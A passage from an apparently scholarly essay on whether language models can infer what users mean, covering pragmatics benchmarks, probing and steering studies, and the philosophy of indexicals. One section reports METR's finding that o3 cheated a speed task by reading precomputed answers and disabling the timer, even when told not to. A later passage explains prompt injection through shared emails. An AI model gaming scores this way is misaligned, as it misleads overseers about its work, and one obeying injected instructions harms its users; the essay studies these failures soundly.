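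Some of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a question. In one item, an older sibling offers to carry some of the shopping for a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries. People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to imply that the younger sibling couldn't cope. In the draft example, an assistant making this sort of mistake might decide that a user who mentions "her" is nervous about her, and soften the letter's wording when it only needed commas.

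### What later training adds

To find out when in training models acquire these abilities, Yu and colleagues built ALTPRAG, a dataset in which each item pairs two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. For example, one colleague asks another on a Friday whether they are going to the gym. In one reply, the speaker says yes and admits to having been slacking off. The other reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

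The study compared models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after learning to imitate model answers, and after further training on which of two answers people prefer. GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations out of ten against reference explanations. Models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6 after the first stage, and models that had completed all three generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 picked the fully trained version of a seven-billion-parameter model over its text-predicting version 89% of the time. The second stage didn't always help. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the text-predicting version beat the version trained to imitate answers in 57% of comparisons.

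Some of the improvement may be in explaining rather than in understanding. Preference training teaches models to write answers that people like, and a judge may reward a well-written explanation of a point that an earlier version had also understood. Two human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but they could have had the same bias. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem, and models trained only to predict text did fairly well on it too. Such models couldn't do the task at all in Lupyan and Yang's Jabberwocky study, so the yes-or-no test gives better evidence that predicting text teaches a model something about speakers' intentions.

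### The same request in different words

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that a good answer doesn't show that a model understood the request, since the model might have reacted to familiar wording. A traveller who wants to reach Terminal B quickly might ask for the fastest route, a shortcut, or the way to the gate for flight 718. A model that understands the traveller should respond in the same way each time.

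Their definition has two conditions. Let τ(*p*) be the intent behind a prompt *p*, and let π(· | *p*) be the probabilities of the model's possible responses to it. For any two prompts *p* and *q*:

- if τ(*p*) = τ(*q*), then π(· | *p*) = π(· | *q*);
- if τ(*p*) ≠ τ(*q*), then π(· | *p*) ≠ π(· | *q*).

Real models never meet these conditions exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how nearly they do. They ask questions with numerical answers and split the variance of the answers *v* into three parts, where *I* is the intent:

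$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}}+\underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p\mid I}(E[v\mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v\mid p)\big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Suppose people ask a model how long a drive will take, using one of two wordings to ask about one of two trips. The model's answers average 4 hours for the shorter trip and 7 for the longer one, so differences in intent contribute a variance of 2.25. One wording raises the average by an hour and the other lowers it by an hour, which adds 1 to the variance. If answers to the same prompt have a variance of 0.75, the total is 4. Intent then accounts for 56% of the variation, wording for 25%, and differences between answers to the same prompt for 19%. If the model understood its users, intent would account for a large share of the variation and wording for almost none.

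The experiment used 24 questions about subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each had 12 versions with different intents, and each version had 10 wordings, which the researchers produced by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers of two small Llama models, and about 50% in three larger Llama and Gemma models. Size did not fully explain the difference, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. The effect of wording relative to that of intent was also greater in the larger models.

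These figures are less informative about understanding than the title suggests. The experiment varied intent by changing a detail of the question, such as the income in a tax question, so a model could score well by noticing the number. The definition also tests consistency rather than correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. An assistant could satisfy both conditions even if it proofread every letter it was asked to shorten and shortened every letter it was asked to proofread.

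A deeper problem is that τ assigns exactly one intent to each prompt. No such function exists if the same words can express two intentions, as "clean this up" can. The definition rules out the underdetermination that premise 4 of the recoverability argument describes. It also implies that a good listener, such as the pragmatic listener in the RSA example, fails to understand the user because it responds differently to "proofread" and "clean up", even though a user who wants corrections might say either. Kunievsky and Evans offer a looser version that lets an evaluator judge which prompts share an intent and ignores small differences between responses, but it still gives each prompt a single intent.

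### A wish that a model represents but may not act on

All these tests evaluate a model by its answers. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked inside models to see whether they can register what a user wants but fail to act on it.

Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. Both messages in a pair end identically, for instance with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The opening shows whether the person wants recognition or evaluation. Someone who wants recognition says they are proud of the thing and don't usually share their work, while someone who wants evaluation asks the reader to be blunt about its flaws. The pairs cover 60 objects, with eight phrasings of each opening.

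A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a small, separate program trained to predict a label from those numbers. If it predicts correctly for messages it wasn't trained on, the numbers must contain information about the label. Kwon trained a probe on the numbers from just before the model would begin its reply, to predict which of the two things the user wanted. For Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, the probe was right every time (an accuracy of 1.00).

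Probes can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Kwon ran several controls. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on messages with the eighth, so it couldn't rely on particular words it had seen. A program that only counted words scored 0.48 on the same task, which is about chance. When Kwon shuffled the labels, the probe scored at most 0.61 at any reported layer. Its accuracy with the real labels rose from 0.74 in an early layer to 1.00 in a later one, which suggests that the model had to compute the distinction.

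The openings that asked for evaluation also contained an instruction, so the probe might have detected only the presence of an instruction. Kwon therefore rewrote the other openings as requests to celebrate and not to criticise. The probe's accuracy was still between 0.90 and 1.00 in four models, compared with 0.69 for counting words. It was 0.99 in two models that had not had instruction training, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models already learn something about intentions from text prediction.

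The score of 1.00 is of limited significance because users in the main test more or less say what they want. In a harder test, they only hint at it. For example, a user might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests that they would like it admired, or that it is going in their portfolio, which suggests that they want to hear about any faults. Across six models, the probe identified the unstated wish with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy. Counting words scored 0.65, so the wording alone revealed some of the answer.

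The probe might also have been detecting warmth, since birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. Kwon trained a probe only on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy was 0.83 in one model but only 0.63 in another, so it had picked up something besides warmth, though not always reliably. When the unstated wish was instead for either sympathy or help with a problem, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

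In its replies, however, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and otherwise gave feedback that nobody had asked for. Kwon then tried *steering*, which means adding a list of numbers to one of the model's layers as it writes. The numbers came from the pattern that best separated the two wishes at that layer.

| Model | Honours the wish for recognition | With steering |
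|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The probe separated the two stated wishes perfectly in all six models, but only the first three often failed to give recognition when it was the stated wish. On Qwen2.5-3B, a plain instruction worked nearly as well as steering, raising the score to 0.93. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45. Kwon suggests the model treated this as permission to help.

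Kwon concludes that models represent what a user wants more reliably than they act on it. The steering results support this, since changing a model internally can produce the right reply without new information from the user. But a successful probe shows only that information is present, and Kwon had specified in advance the two wishes the probe had to distinguish. A model replying to a real message has to pick out the relevant wish from everything else its layers encode. Steering was also imprecise. In the two smaller Qwen models, it reduced feedback to people who *had* asked for it from about 0.8 to about 0.1. Kwon argues that steering wasn't simply suppressing feedback, because the steering direction was almost unrelated to the one that best predicted whether a reply gave any.

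The study covers open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from one contrast in messages that Kwon wrote. The largest model honoured the wish for recognition 78% of the time without steering. Only the companies that build the leading models can run the same test on them. Kwon also acknowledges that offering an unrequested suggestion isn't always a failure, since a kind reader might do it too.

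Even so, the distinction matters for the recoverability argument. The sceptic says that a model can't serve an intention it can't identify. An assistant that criticises a birdhouse its maker only wanted someone to admire may not be an example of this, because it may have had all the information it needed. In that case, better training might help, but more context about the user wouldn't.

### Cheating that a model said the user did not want

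A model can also state correctly what a user intends and still do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a certain calculation. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software, which had already computed it, and disabled the timer, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

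After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended, so it may sometimes have cheated because it misread the user's intention.

This evidence is limited because o3 was asked only afterwards whether its plan fit the user's intention. The question rather suggests that the plan doesn't fit, and o3 might not have considered the matter until then. But on another task, METR's prompt told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way or, in other attempts, not to cheat. This made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction. Cheating was rare overall, at 0.7% of attempts across one large set of tasks, though on one task in another set o3 eventually cheated every time.

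METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also rewards it for finding ways to get a high score without doing the work. That has little to do with whether intentions can be recovered from text. Christiano's shopper with the apples is trying to do the right thing and only needs better information. In METR's clearest case, o3 could say what the user wanted but wasn't trying to do it. This is a failure of intent alignment in Christiano's sense, and even an assistant that knew exactly what its users wanted might have it.

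### Who decides what the speaker meant

The correct answers in the comprehension tests rarely come from the speaker. Kwon set the labels when writing the messages. In ALTPRAG, GPT-4o wrote both the replies and the explanations of their intended meaning, and three of the researchers approved them. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compares models with the range of interpretations that people gave to each prompt. This avoids choosing one right answer, but it still measures agreement with readers rather than with the speaker.

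Arai and Ren's study shows how much the choice can matter. GPT-4o invented each situation to fit an intended reading, and then five people said what they thought the speaker was implying. After the researchers discarded every item on which fewer than four people agreed, the people's answer matched the intended reading 81% of the time in a standard sample. When the two differ, it is hard to say which is right, because the speaker is fictional and had no actual intention.

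These tests assume premise 2 of the recoverability argument, because the designer gives each message a definite intention before the model replies. A high score therefore can't show that real users have such intentions. Discarding the items that people disagree about also removes many of the cases that make premise 4 plausible. Yu and colleagues kept 650 of their 1,298 items, each approved by all three reviewers. That is a sensible way to build a fair test, but the scores apply mostly to messages whose meaning is already clear to outsiders.

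Outsiders are usually right about what a user means, because people choose their words to be understood. This defence of the tests is weakest when a user has left something out because it seemed obvious, as in the draft example.

### Asking the person who wrote it

A better test would compare a model's interpretation of a message with what its writer intended. *On the Same Wavelength?* comes close with a party game in which people wrote clues to convey a number the researchers had given them. The strongest models guessed these numbers about as accurately as people did, although the researchers made the task easier by using only the clue for each number that other people had understood best.

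Outside games, writers and readers disagree more often. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected tweets whose writers had labelled them as sarcastic or not, and found that the best programs of the time did badly on them. According to *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), programs trained on other people's labels scored up to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, when tested on such labels but only 0.33 on the writers' own. Those programs are now very old, but the difference shows how much a test's results can depend on whether the labels come from the writers or from other people.

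*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other people and five language models could identify the emotions expressed in 729 social media posts. The writers of the posts had chosen the emotions from a list of 27 or marked the post as neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and people who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. All the scores were low, partly because the list was long and included emotions that are easily confused, such as "joy" and "excitement". But even if the models lacked something that human readers have, they still scored higher. The study concerns emotions, though, which people often reveal without intending anyone to recognise them.

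The closest thing to a test with real requests is *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks they chose and privately noted why they sent their messages. Three leading models of early 2026 then tried to infer these reasons from the conversation. Another model compared each guess with the user's note and scored the similarity from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.93, which Jin and colleagues take to show that users' thoughts are difficult to infer.

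Many of the notes, however, describe something other than what the message meant. One user who was getting advice on time management wrote that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the user wanted advice on handling the interruptions. This guess got the lowest score because the user explained in their note that they had felt close to a solution, remembered another problem, and mentioned it so that the advice would suit them better. The guess is a good account of what the user was asking for. In the note, the user explained why they asked for it then, which is closer to a further goal in Grice's sense.

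Another of the low scores looks like a real misunderstanding. A learner who had just read about the switches on a motorcycle asked, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean knowing about the switches. In their note, the user mentioned avoiding arrest and riding safely, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the user was asking whether a learner needs a licence. Even with the note, it isn't certain what the user meant by "it".

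The scoring model also rated how well each message covered the reason its author gave, and the average was only 3.22. The two scores measure slightly different things, but they suggest that much of what the models missed was never in the message. This supports premise 4 for further goals but does not settle whether it holds for communicative intentions.

Asking the writer what they meant also has problems. People may tidy up their reasons when they know they must write them down, and they can be wrong about themselves. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people correctly reported what they most often used language models for. That question covered months of habits, and people are surely better at saying what they meant a moment ago. But a writer asked to choose a reading may also settle on one they hadn't considered before.

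A more direct test would have a model write down its reading of a real request before acting on it, then ask the user whether that reading is what they meant. For the draft example, the model might write, "Correct the spelling and leave the tone alone." The user should be able to answer yes, no, or "I hadn't thought about the tone". If many users gave the third answer, premise 2 would be false for many ordinary requests, and no test that fixes the intention in advance could show this.

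## Indexicals: "I", "this" and "tomorrow" in a prompt

To work out which day a user means by "tomorrow", a language model needs both the word's meaning in English and the date on which the user wrote it. The word itself doesn't reveal that date. Indexicals are therefore the clearest support for premise 3 of the recoverability argument, that the model's evidence about the intention is text.

### The rule for a word and what it picks out

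Most philosophers still start from the theory of indexicals in Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning that an indexical has. Its *character* is a rule that competent speakers know, at least implicitly, and that stays the same whoever uses the word. Its *content* is what the rule picks out on a particular occasion.

Kaplan treats a context *c* as a combination of an agent (the person speaking or writing), a time, a place and a possible world. The character of a word is a function that takes a context and returns a content:

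$$\text{I}: c\mapsto \text{the agent of } c \qquad\qquad \text{tomorrow}: c\mapsto \text{the day after the day of } c$$

If two people send an assistant the message in the draft example, one on Monday and the other on Friday, the characters are the same but the contents differ. Conversely, someone who writes "I'm sending it tomorrow" on Monday and "I'm sending it today" on Tuesday has used two words with different characters to pick out the same day.

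The draft example contains five indexicals:

| Word | Rule | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "you" | whoever the user is addressing | whom the user is addressing |
| "this" | something the user is indicating | what the user is indicating |
| "I" | the user | who the user is |
| "her" | a female person the user is indicating | which one |
| "tomorrow" | the day after the day of writing | the date where the user is |

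Kaplan called "I" and "tomorrow" *pure indexicals*, because the rule for each word and the context are enough to determine what it refers to. A speaker who says "I" refers to himself even if he points at somebody else or believes he is somebody else. Kaplan called words such as "this" and "her" *true demonstratives*, because the speaker has to do or intend something more. "You" doesn't fit neatly into either group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, it usually refers to the addressee, but the speaker's intentions may help determine who the addressee is.

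An assistant can usually interpret the pure indexicals by using the user's account to identify "I" and a clock to identify "tomorrow". But a user who writes at half past midnight on Tuesday, before going to bed, quite likely means later that Tuesday by "tomorrow", while Kaplan's rule gives Wednesday. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, who says his theory is about what words mean, not what speakers mean by them. The assistant has to work out what the speaker means, so it needs a guess about the user as well as a clock.

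### Pointing at the wrong picture

Kaplan originally thought that a true demonstrative needs a *demonstration*, typically a pointing gesture. The speaker needn't do anything special if the situation makes the object obvious, as when someone shouts "Stop that man" and only one man is rushing towards the door. Similarly, "this" in "clean this up" needs no explanation if the user has pasted in one draft and nothing else.

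A speaker can point at one thing while meaning to refer to another. In an earlier paper, "Dthat", Kaplan imagines pointing, without turning to look, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and saying that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced the Carnap picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan concludes that he would have said something false about the picture of Agnew, even though he meant to talk about the one of Carnap.

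He later gave intentions a larger role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by 1989 he thought that the speaker's *directing intention* is what matters, at least when the speaker can perceive the object. This is the intention to point at something the speaker has focused on, and the gesture only shows others this intention. It isn't obvious how to apply this to the picture, which the speaker can't see. The speaker intends to point at both the picture behind him and the picture of Carnap, wrongly believing that they are the same picture. Critics of intention-based theories think such conflicts are common. A woman who says "he" may intend to refer to Joe, to the man in front of her and to the man everyone else is discussing, without realising that they are different people.

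A user can make the same kind of mistake by accidentally pasting in last week's version of the letter. If the gesture determines the referent, "this" refers to last week's version. If the referent depends on the user's intention to talk about the letter they are about to send, "this" refers to a text that the assistant has never seen. Howard Wettstein instead holds that the referent depends on which cues the speaker appears, to a competent and attentive hearer, to be relying on, which again favours last week's version. Jeffrey King requires both that the speaker intend the object and that an attentive hearer would take the speaker to intend it. No version of the letter meets both conditions, so on King's account "this" seems to refer to nothing.

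The assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can edit only the text it has, and the user will want to know about the mistake whichever theory is right. The assistant should notice the mistake if the user has pasted in a parking ticket, but it probably can't if they have pasted in last week's letter, and neither could a human editor with the same information.

No gesture accompanies "her", but the draft may help identify who it refers to. If the draft begins "Dear Maria", "her" is probably Maria. If the letter is to Maria about her daughter, "her" could be either of them, but Maria is still likelier because people usually send letters to the person they address.

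Una Stojnić and others think that language settles more of these cases than it seems to. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him," for example, "him" is Stanley if the two sentences describe similar events, but Phil if the second describes a result of the first, with Liz poking Phil because he tickled Stanley. On their view, the relation between the sentences is part of the linguistic structure, and a hearer who has identified it doesn't need to infer the speaker's intentions as well. This would help language models, which learn a great deal about linguistic structure from their training. But critics have pointed out that a hearer still has to work out which relation the speaker meant, and that may require inferring the speaker's intentions.

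### Messages that wait to be read

Kaplan's theory also has trouble with messages that people write or record at one time and others receive later. In *Demonstratives*, he notes that "I", "here" and "now" seem to require the agent of a context to be at the context's place at the context's time. If so, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, and "I am not here now" is always false. Yet people used to record that second sentence on their answering machines, and callers took it to be true. Kozyreva attributes this puzzle to the philosopher Alan Sidelle.

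Kaplan had noticed the example himself. He wrote in a footnote that we should assume "now" refers to the time of playback, but he didn't explain why. Philosophers have since proposed several explanations:

- Sidelle suggests that someone who records a greeting is arranging to make an utterance later, when a caller hears it.
- Stefano Predelli thinks that we should interpret the words relative to the context the speaker intends, such as the time at which they expect someone to hear the message.
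- Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, argues that recording devices introduce special contexts, with their own conventions for using indexicals.
- In *On Detonating*, the proposal is that a speaker sets a condition for "now", such as someone calling, and the word picks out the time when the condition is met.
- Ciecierski, in *A Note on the Demonstrative Uses of Indexicals*, keeps Kaplan's rule but treats this "now" as a demonstrative. Kaplan already accepted such a use of "here", as when someone points to a city on a map and says, "In two weeks, I will be here."

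These accounts can disagree when things don't go to plan. Suppose I leave a note on my door saying "I'm out now", expecting a friend at noon, and the friend arrives at three. On Predelli's account, "now" refers to noon, but on the account in *On Detonating* it presumably refers to three, if the condition I set was that someone reads the note.

*I'm here now; but I won't be here* (Connolly, 2017) defends the classical account that most of the others reject or modify. The title comes from an acceptable message, "I'm here now, but I won't be here when you get this message", in which "now" refers to the time of recording. So recording a message can't be enough to shift "now" to the time of playback, and a convention for answering machines would have to allow for both uses.

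The puzzle arises when people save prompts and run them later, but not for most messages to an assistant, because the model processes those within seconds. A user who schedules the prompt "List what I have to do tomorrow" to run every evening wants "tomorrow" to mean the day after each run. The idea of setting a condition fits this well, since the condition is met again every time the prompt runs.

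A standing instruction, which the user writes once and the assistant receives with every later conversation, may need the opposite treatment. If someone wrote in March, "I'm revising for my exams now, so keep your answers short," then "now" refers to a few weeks in the spring. An assistant that took "now" to mean the time of each new conversation would conclude that the user was still revising long after the exams. A program retrieves both texts from storage, so the way they reach the model doesn't show which treatment is right. The assistant has to consider what the user was trying to arrange, and for the standing instruction it also needs to know when the user wrote it.

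Forwarded emails are simpler in principle. If an email says "Could you let me know by tomorrow?", Kaplan's ordinary rule works as long as the assistant applies it to the day the sender wrote the email. The date is normally in the header, but users often paste in only the body.

The draft can also raise the puzzle. The user plans to send the letter tomorrow, and suppose it ends, "See you tomorrow." They may have counted from today, in which case the sentence will be wrong by the time she reads it. Or they may have allowed for the delay and mean the day after the letter is sent. Even if the assistant knows today's date and the sending date, it may still have to ask whether to change the sentence, unless the user's calendar shows when the two are meeting.

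### Whose "I", and whose wish

Kaplan's rule for "I" assumes that one person counts as the speaker. In his 1979 essay "Footing", the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The *animator* produces the words, by voice or by hand. The *author* chooses them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. When a press secretary reads out a statement that an official has written for a minister, a different person fills each role.

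The user fills all three roles in "Can you clean this up before I send it to her tomorrow?" After the assistant edits the letter, the user is still its principal but no longer its only author. If the user is helping their mother write to her landlady, the mother is the principal, and "I" refers to her in the letter but to the user in the request. An assistant that confuses the two might sign the letter with the user's name. If the landlady's last email is below the draft, the user has only passed it on, and any "I" in it refers to the landlady, who wrote it.

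In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is, for "here" in its output to refer to its location, and who "us" and "them" could be if the model doesn't intend to refer to anyone in particular. Their questions, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, are about what a model says for itself, not the "I" in a letter that a person will send.

Goffman's roles also help show whose wishes the text expresses. Suppose the landlady's email says, "Please delete my old phone number." She is asking the user, so an assistant with access to the user's contacts shouldn't delete the number merely because the user pasted in her email. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information, not as instructions to Claude. In an attack known as prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in emails or web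 pages that an assistant will read. The attack works if the model treats the attacker's wishes as the user's.

Users can also adopt other people's wishes. If a user pastes in a friend's comments on the letter and adds "Do all of this", the friend wrote the suggestions, but the user now wants the assistant to carry them out. A harder case is a prompt copied from a website, such as "You are a ruthless editor. I want you to spare nothing." The "I" is certainly the user, who sent the words as their own request. But they may have chosen the prompt because it was popular, and be dismayed when the assistant follows it. Like someone who signs a form without reading it closely, they are responsible for the request, but it is weak evidence of what they want.

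### Tests of quoted and unquoted indexicals

Researchers have tested whether models can tell from whose perspective to interpret "I" or "tomorrow" in a sentence. An early study used Turkish. Unlike in English, a Turkish sentence that translates word for word as "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that Burak thinks that Burak graduated. If "graduated" is an ordinary verb, "I" can refer to either Burak or the speaker, and hearers use context to decide. If it has a noun-like form, a little like "my having graduated" in English, "I" can refer only to the speaker.

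Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024), in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, wrote 156 multiple-choice questions about such sentences. Each sentence followed a short story that made one of the two readings more natural. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly when the verb was ordinary, but only 55% when it had the noun-like form. It seems to have chosen the reading that suited the story even when the grammar ruled it out. The speaker was the right answer to three-quarters of the questions, so always choosing the speaker would have scored 75%. GPT-4 scored 72% overall, and only one of the five models beat 75%, by one point.

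In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) ran a larger test in English, where quotation marks usually determine whom "I" refers to. In "Peter says I am smart", "I" refers to the speaker, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter. The test used 100 sentences for each of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, and after two stories, making 1,600 questions. One story might describe Peter as arrogant, which makes it tempting to think that he is praising himself, and the other might describe him as kind. A good reader should ignore the story and go by the quotation marks.

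The four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 99% accuracy when "I" was outside quotation marks. Inside them, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged over 94% and Claude 89%, but DeepSeek fell to 17% when the story pointed to the wrong person. All four did worse with "you", especially inside quotation marks. Their choices for "here" outside quotation marks depended almost entirely on the story.

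The results for "tomorrow" were the most one-sided. Claude and Gemini always counted from the day of the person reporting the conversation, so they got every unquoted "tomorrow" right and every quoted one wrong. GPT-4o used the reporter's day 94% of the time and DeepSeek 83%. An assistant that did this would misread a deadline of "tomorrow" in a forwarded email, because it would count from the day the user pasted the email in.

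The scores for "here" may be too harsh. Oğuz and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless the unquoted word referred to the speaker's location, but people also use "here" for a place they have been describing. The researchers didn't test people on the same questions for comparison. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are little evidence of how current models perform. Even so, the tests show that a model can handle "I" almost perfectly and fail with "tomorrow", although the rule for quoted words is the same for both. The questions contained all the context the model needed, so a lack of context doesn't explain its mistakes.

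### Replies that fit without the context

Outside such tests, the text may lack much of what a reader needs. Linguists distinguish an expression's *co-text*, the text around it, from its *context*, which also includes the situation in which someone uses it. Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that people confuse the two when they say that language models understand context. Models relate words to other words, while people also relate them to the world they live in. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and a reader who knows the people involved will often know which.

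Durt thinks co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because the text that models learn from records people using language in real situations. A model trained on many letters of apology, for example, has indirectly learned about the quarrels that led to them.

Pütz (2025), in *Co-textual dopes*, adds that the user and the model produce the co-text of a chat together, and that the user makes sense of it by relating it to a situation the model can't see. Pütz describes the model's part in establishing the context as passive. The model can respond to cues in the co-text, and the user can direct it to the relevant context.

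Suppose the assistant returns the letter and writes, "I've softened the opening so that she doesn't feel blamed. Good luck tomorrow!" The assistant could have written this without knowing who she is or what day it is, though it may seem perceptive to the user, who reads it with a particular woman and a particular Thursday in mind. The assistant has carried "she" and "tomorrow" over from the user's message, and they keep their reference because the same user reads them on the same day. This is often enough. Correcting a comma, for example, doesn't require knowing who "her" refers to. But the user may credit the assistant with knowledge it doesn't have. If the woman hates it when people soften things, the assistant has made the letter worse, and its confident explanation makes this harder to notice.

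### A claim about basic limits

Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, published in 2025, set out what a model would have to do to handle context as people do. Their CONTEXT-ALIGN framework has eleven criteria. In brief, a model should:

1. interpret indexicals and other context-sensitive words in the light of who the user is, where and when they are writing, and why;
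2. keep track of common ground, which is what the parties take themselves to share as background, and keep it separate for different conversations;
3. update its record of what each party has said, asked or promised;
4. follow the topic and the question that the conversation is trying to answer;
5. accept corrections without making the user repeat everything;
6. understand and produce implicatures and other non-literal language;
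7. follow ethical principles without doing disproportionate damage to communication;
8. notice when different audiences or situations have become mixed up, and infer or ask which one the user has in mind;
9. point out misunderstandings and ask about ambiguities;
10. let users check what it takes the context to be;
11. remember earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that language models may face basic limits in meeting these criteria. Their main argument concerns the *context window*, the largest amount of text a model can process at once. When a conversation outgrows it, the model loses the earliest part and may no longer be able to work out who "he" refers to. Developers can summarise the earlier text, enlarge the window or store information elsewhere for the model to retrieve. But a model that keeps too much may mix up separate topics. This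 is called *context collapse*, a term that researchers first used for the way social media merge a person's separate audiences into one. For example, a customer who asks about a software fault and then about a bill may get more advice about the fault.

They also argue that a prompt is a poor substitute for context that two people build together, and that training gives a model one fixed manner for every occasion. They are "inclined to think that these limitations are insurmountable in principle", but add that they might be wrong.

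Leading assistants can now take in several novels' worth of text. Many keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next, receive the date from the software around them, and can search the user's email and calendar with permission. These abilities bear on the first and last criteria. An assistant with access to the user's email might find that the user has written to only one woman this week, and that the two of them are meeting on Friday. The claim about a fixed manner is also out of date. Sterken and Kirkpatrick wrote that nobody could persuade a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without getting round its safeguards, but users can now just ask for one.

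The dilemma about memory remains, and people face it too, but it looks like a difficulty that developers can reduce rather than a limit in principle. To prove it was a limit, someone would have to show that no method of storing and retrieving information could keep the threads apart well enough.

Memory can even make a model's mistakes worse. Suppose the user spent last week complaining to the assistant about their sister, and this week's letter is to their landlady. An assistant with no memory would have left "her" unresolved or asked who it meant. One that remembers last week may assume "her" means the sister and adjust the letter's tone accordingly.

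Gvoždiak is more pessimistic about adding information. He uses "context frustration" to describe models processing ever more text while the context they share with users keeps breaking down. It includes the annoyance of repeatedly explaining a situation to an assistant that still gets it wrong. Gvoždiak borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea that a context is defective when the parties take different things for granted. People tend to correct this as they talk, but Gvoždiak holds that a person and a model can't fully do so, even in principle, because what each can take for granted is too different to compare.

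He supports this with John Searle's argument that no finite set of statements could capture everything we take for granted. Sterken and Kirkpatrick use Searle's example of someone who hears "cut the cake" and reaches for a knife, not a lawnmower, although nobody has mentioned either. But users don't have to rule out the lawnmower when they ask an assistant how to cut a cake. Searle's argument may show that nobody could write the whole background into a prompt, but it doesn't show that a model can't have learned much of it already. And if a complete match in background were necessary, strangers couldn't write to each other either. Gvoždiak's term describes a real experience, but when a user has to explain the quarrel for the third time, the assistant is missing *particular* facts, which it could have kept.

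### What a fuller record would leave open

Taken literally, premise 3 is no longer true of assistants that receive photographs or recordings. Durt would reply that models turn these into symbols too, so even a video reaches them as a kind of text. But if the sceptic defines "text" that broadly, it also includes the date, email headers, the user's calendar and everything the assistant has stored about the user. People read this kind of text for context too, as when a colleague looks at the date on a letter. It is then much harder for the sceptic to defend premise 4, that text is a poor guide to what the user means.

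Some gaps in the draft example are gaps in this record, and developers can fill them. With enough access, an assistant can find out who the user is, what day it is where they are, when the landlady wrote her email and whether she is the only woman the user is writing to. An assistant without this information is at a disadvantage compared with the colleague at the next desk because of how people have set it up, not because it is a language model.

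Other gaps depend on what the user had in mind. The date doesn't settle whether someone who is still up after midnight means Tuesday or Wednesday by "tomorrow", or whether "See you tomorrow" already allows for the delay in sending. A copy of everything on the user's screen doesn't settle whether "this" includes the email underneath the draft. More data can make one answer more likely. A user who always sends letters with the earlier emails attached, for example, may want those left alone. But such data are only evidence of the user's intention, and the colleague has nothing better to go on. The colleague would ask, or make a sensible guess and mention it.

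When a model asks what a user meant, the user may not have had an intention either way. A user who selected everything in the window and pasted it in may not have noticed the email underneath. If so, nothing about the situation could show whether they meant "this" to include the email, because they hadn't thought about it.

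## What wording reveals without the user meaning it

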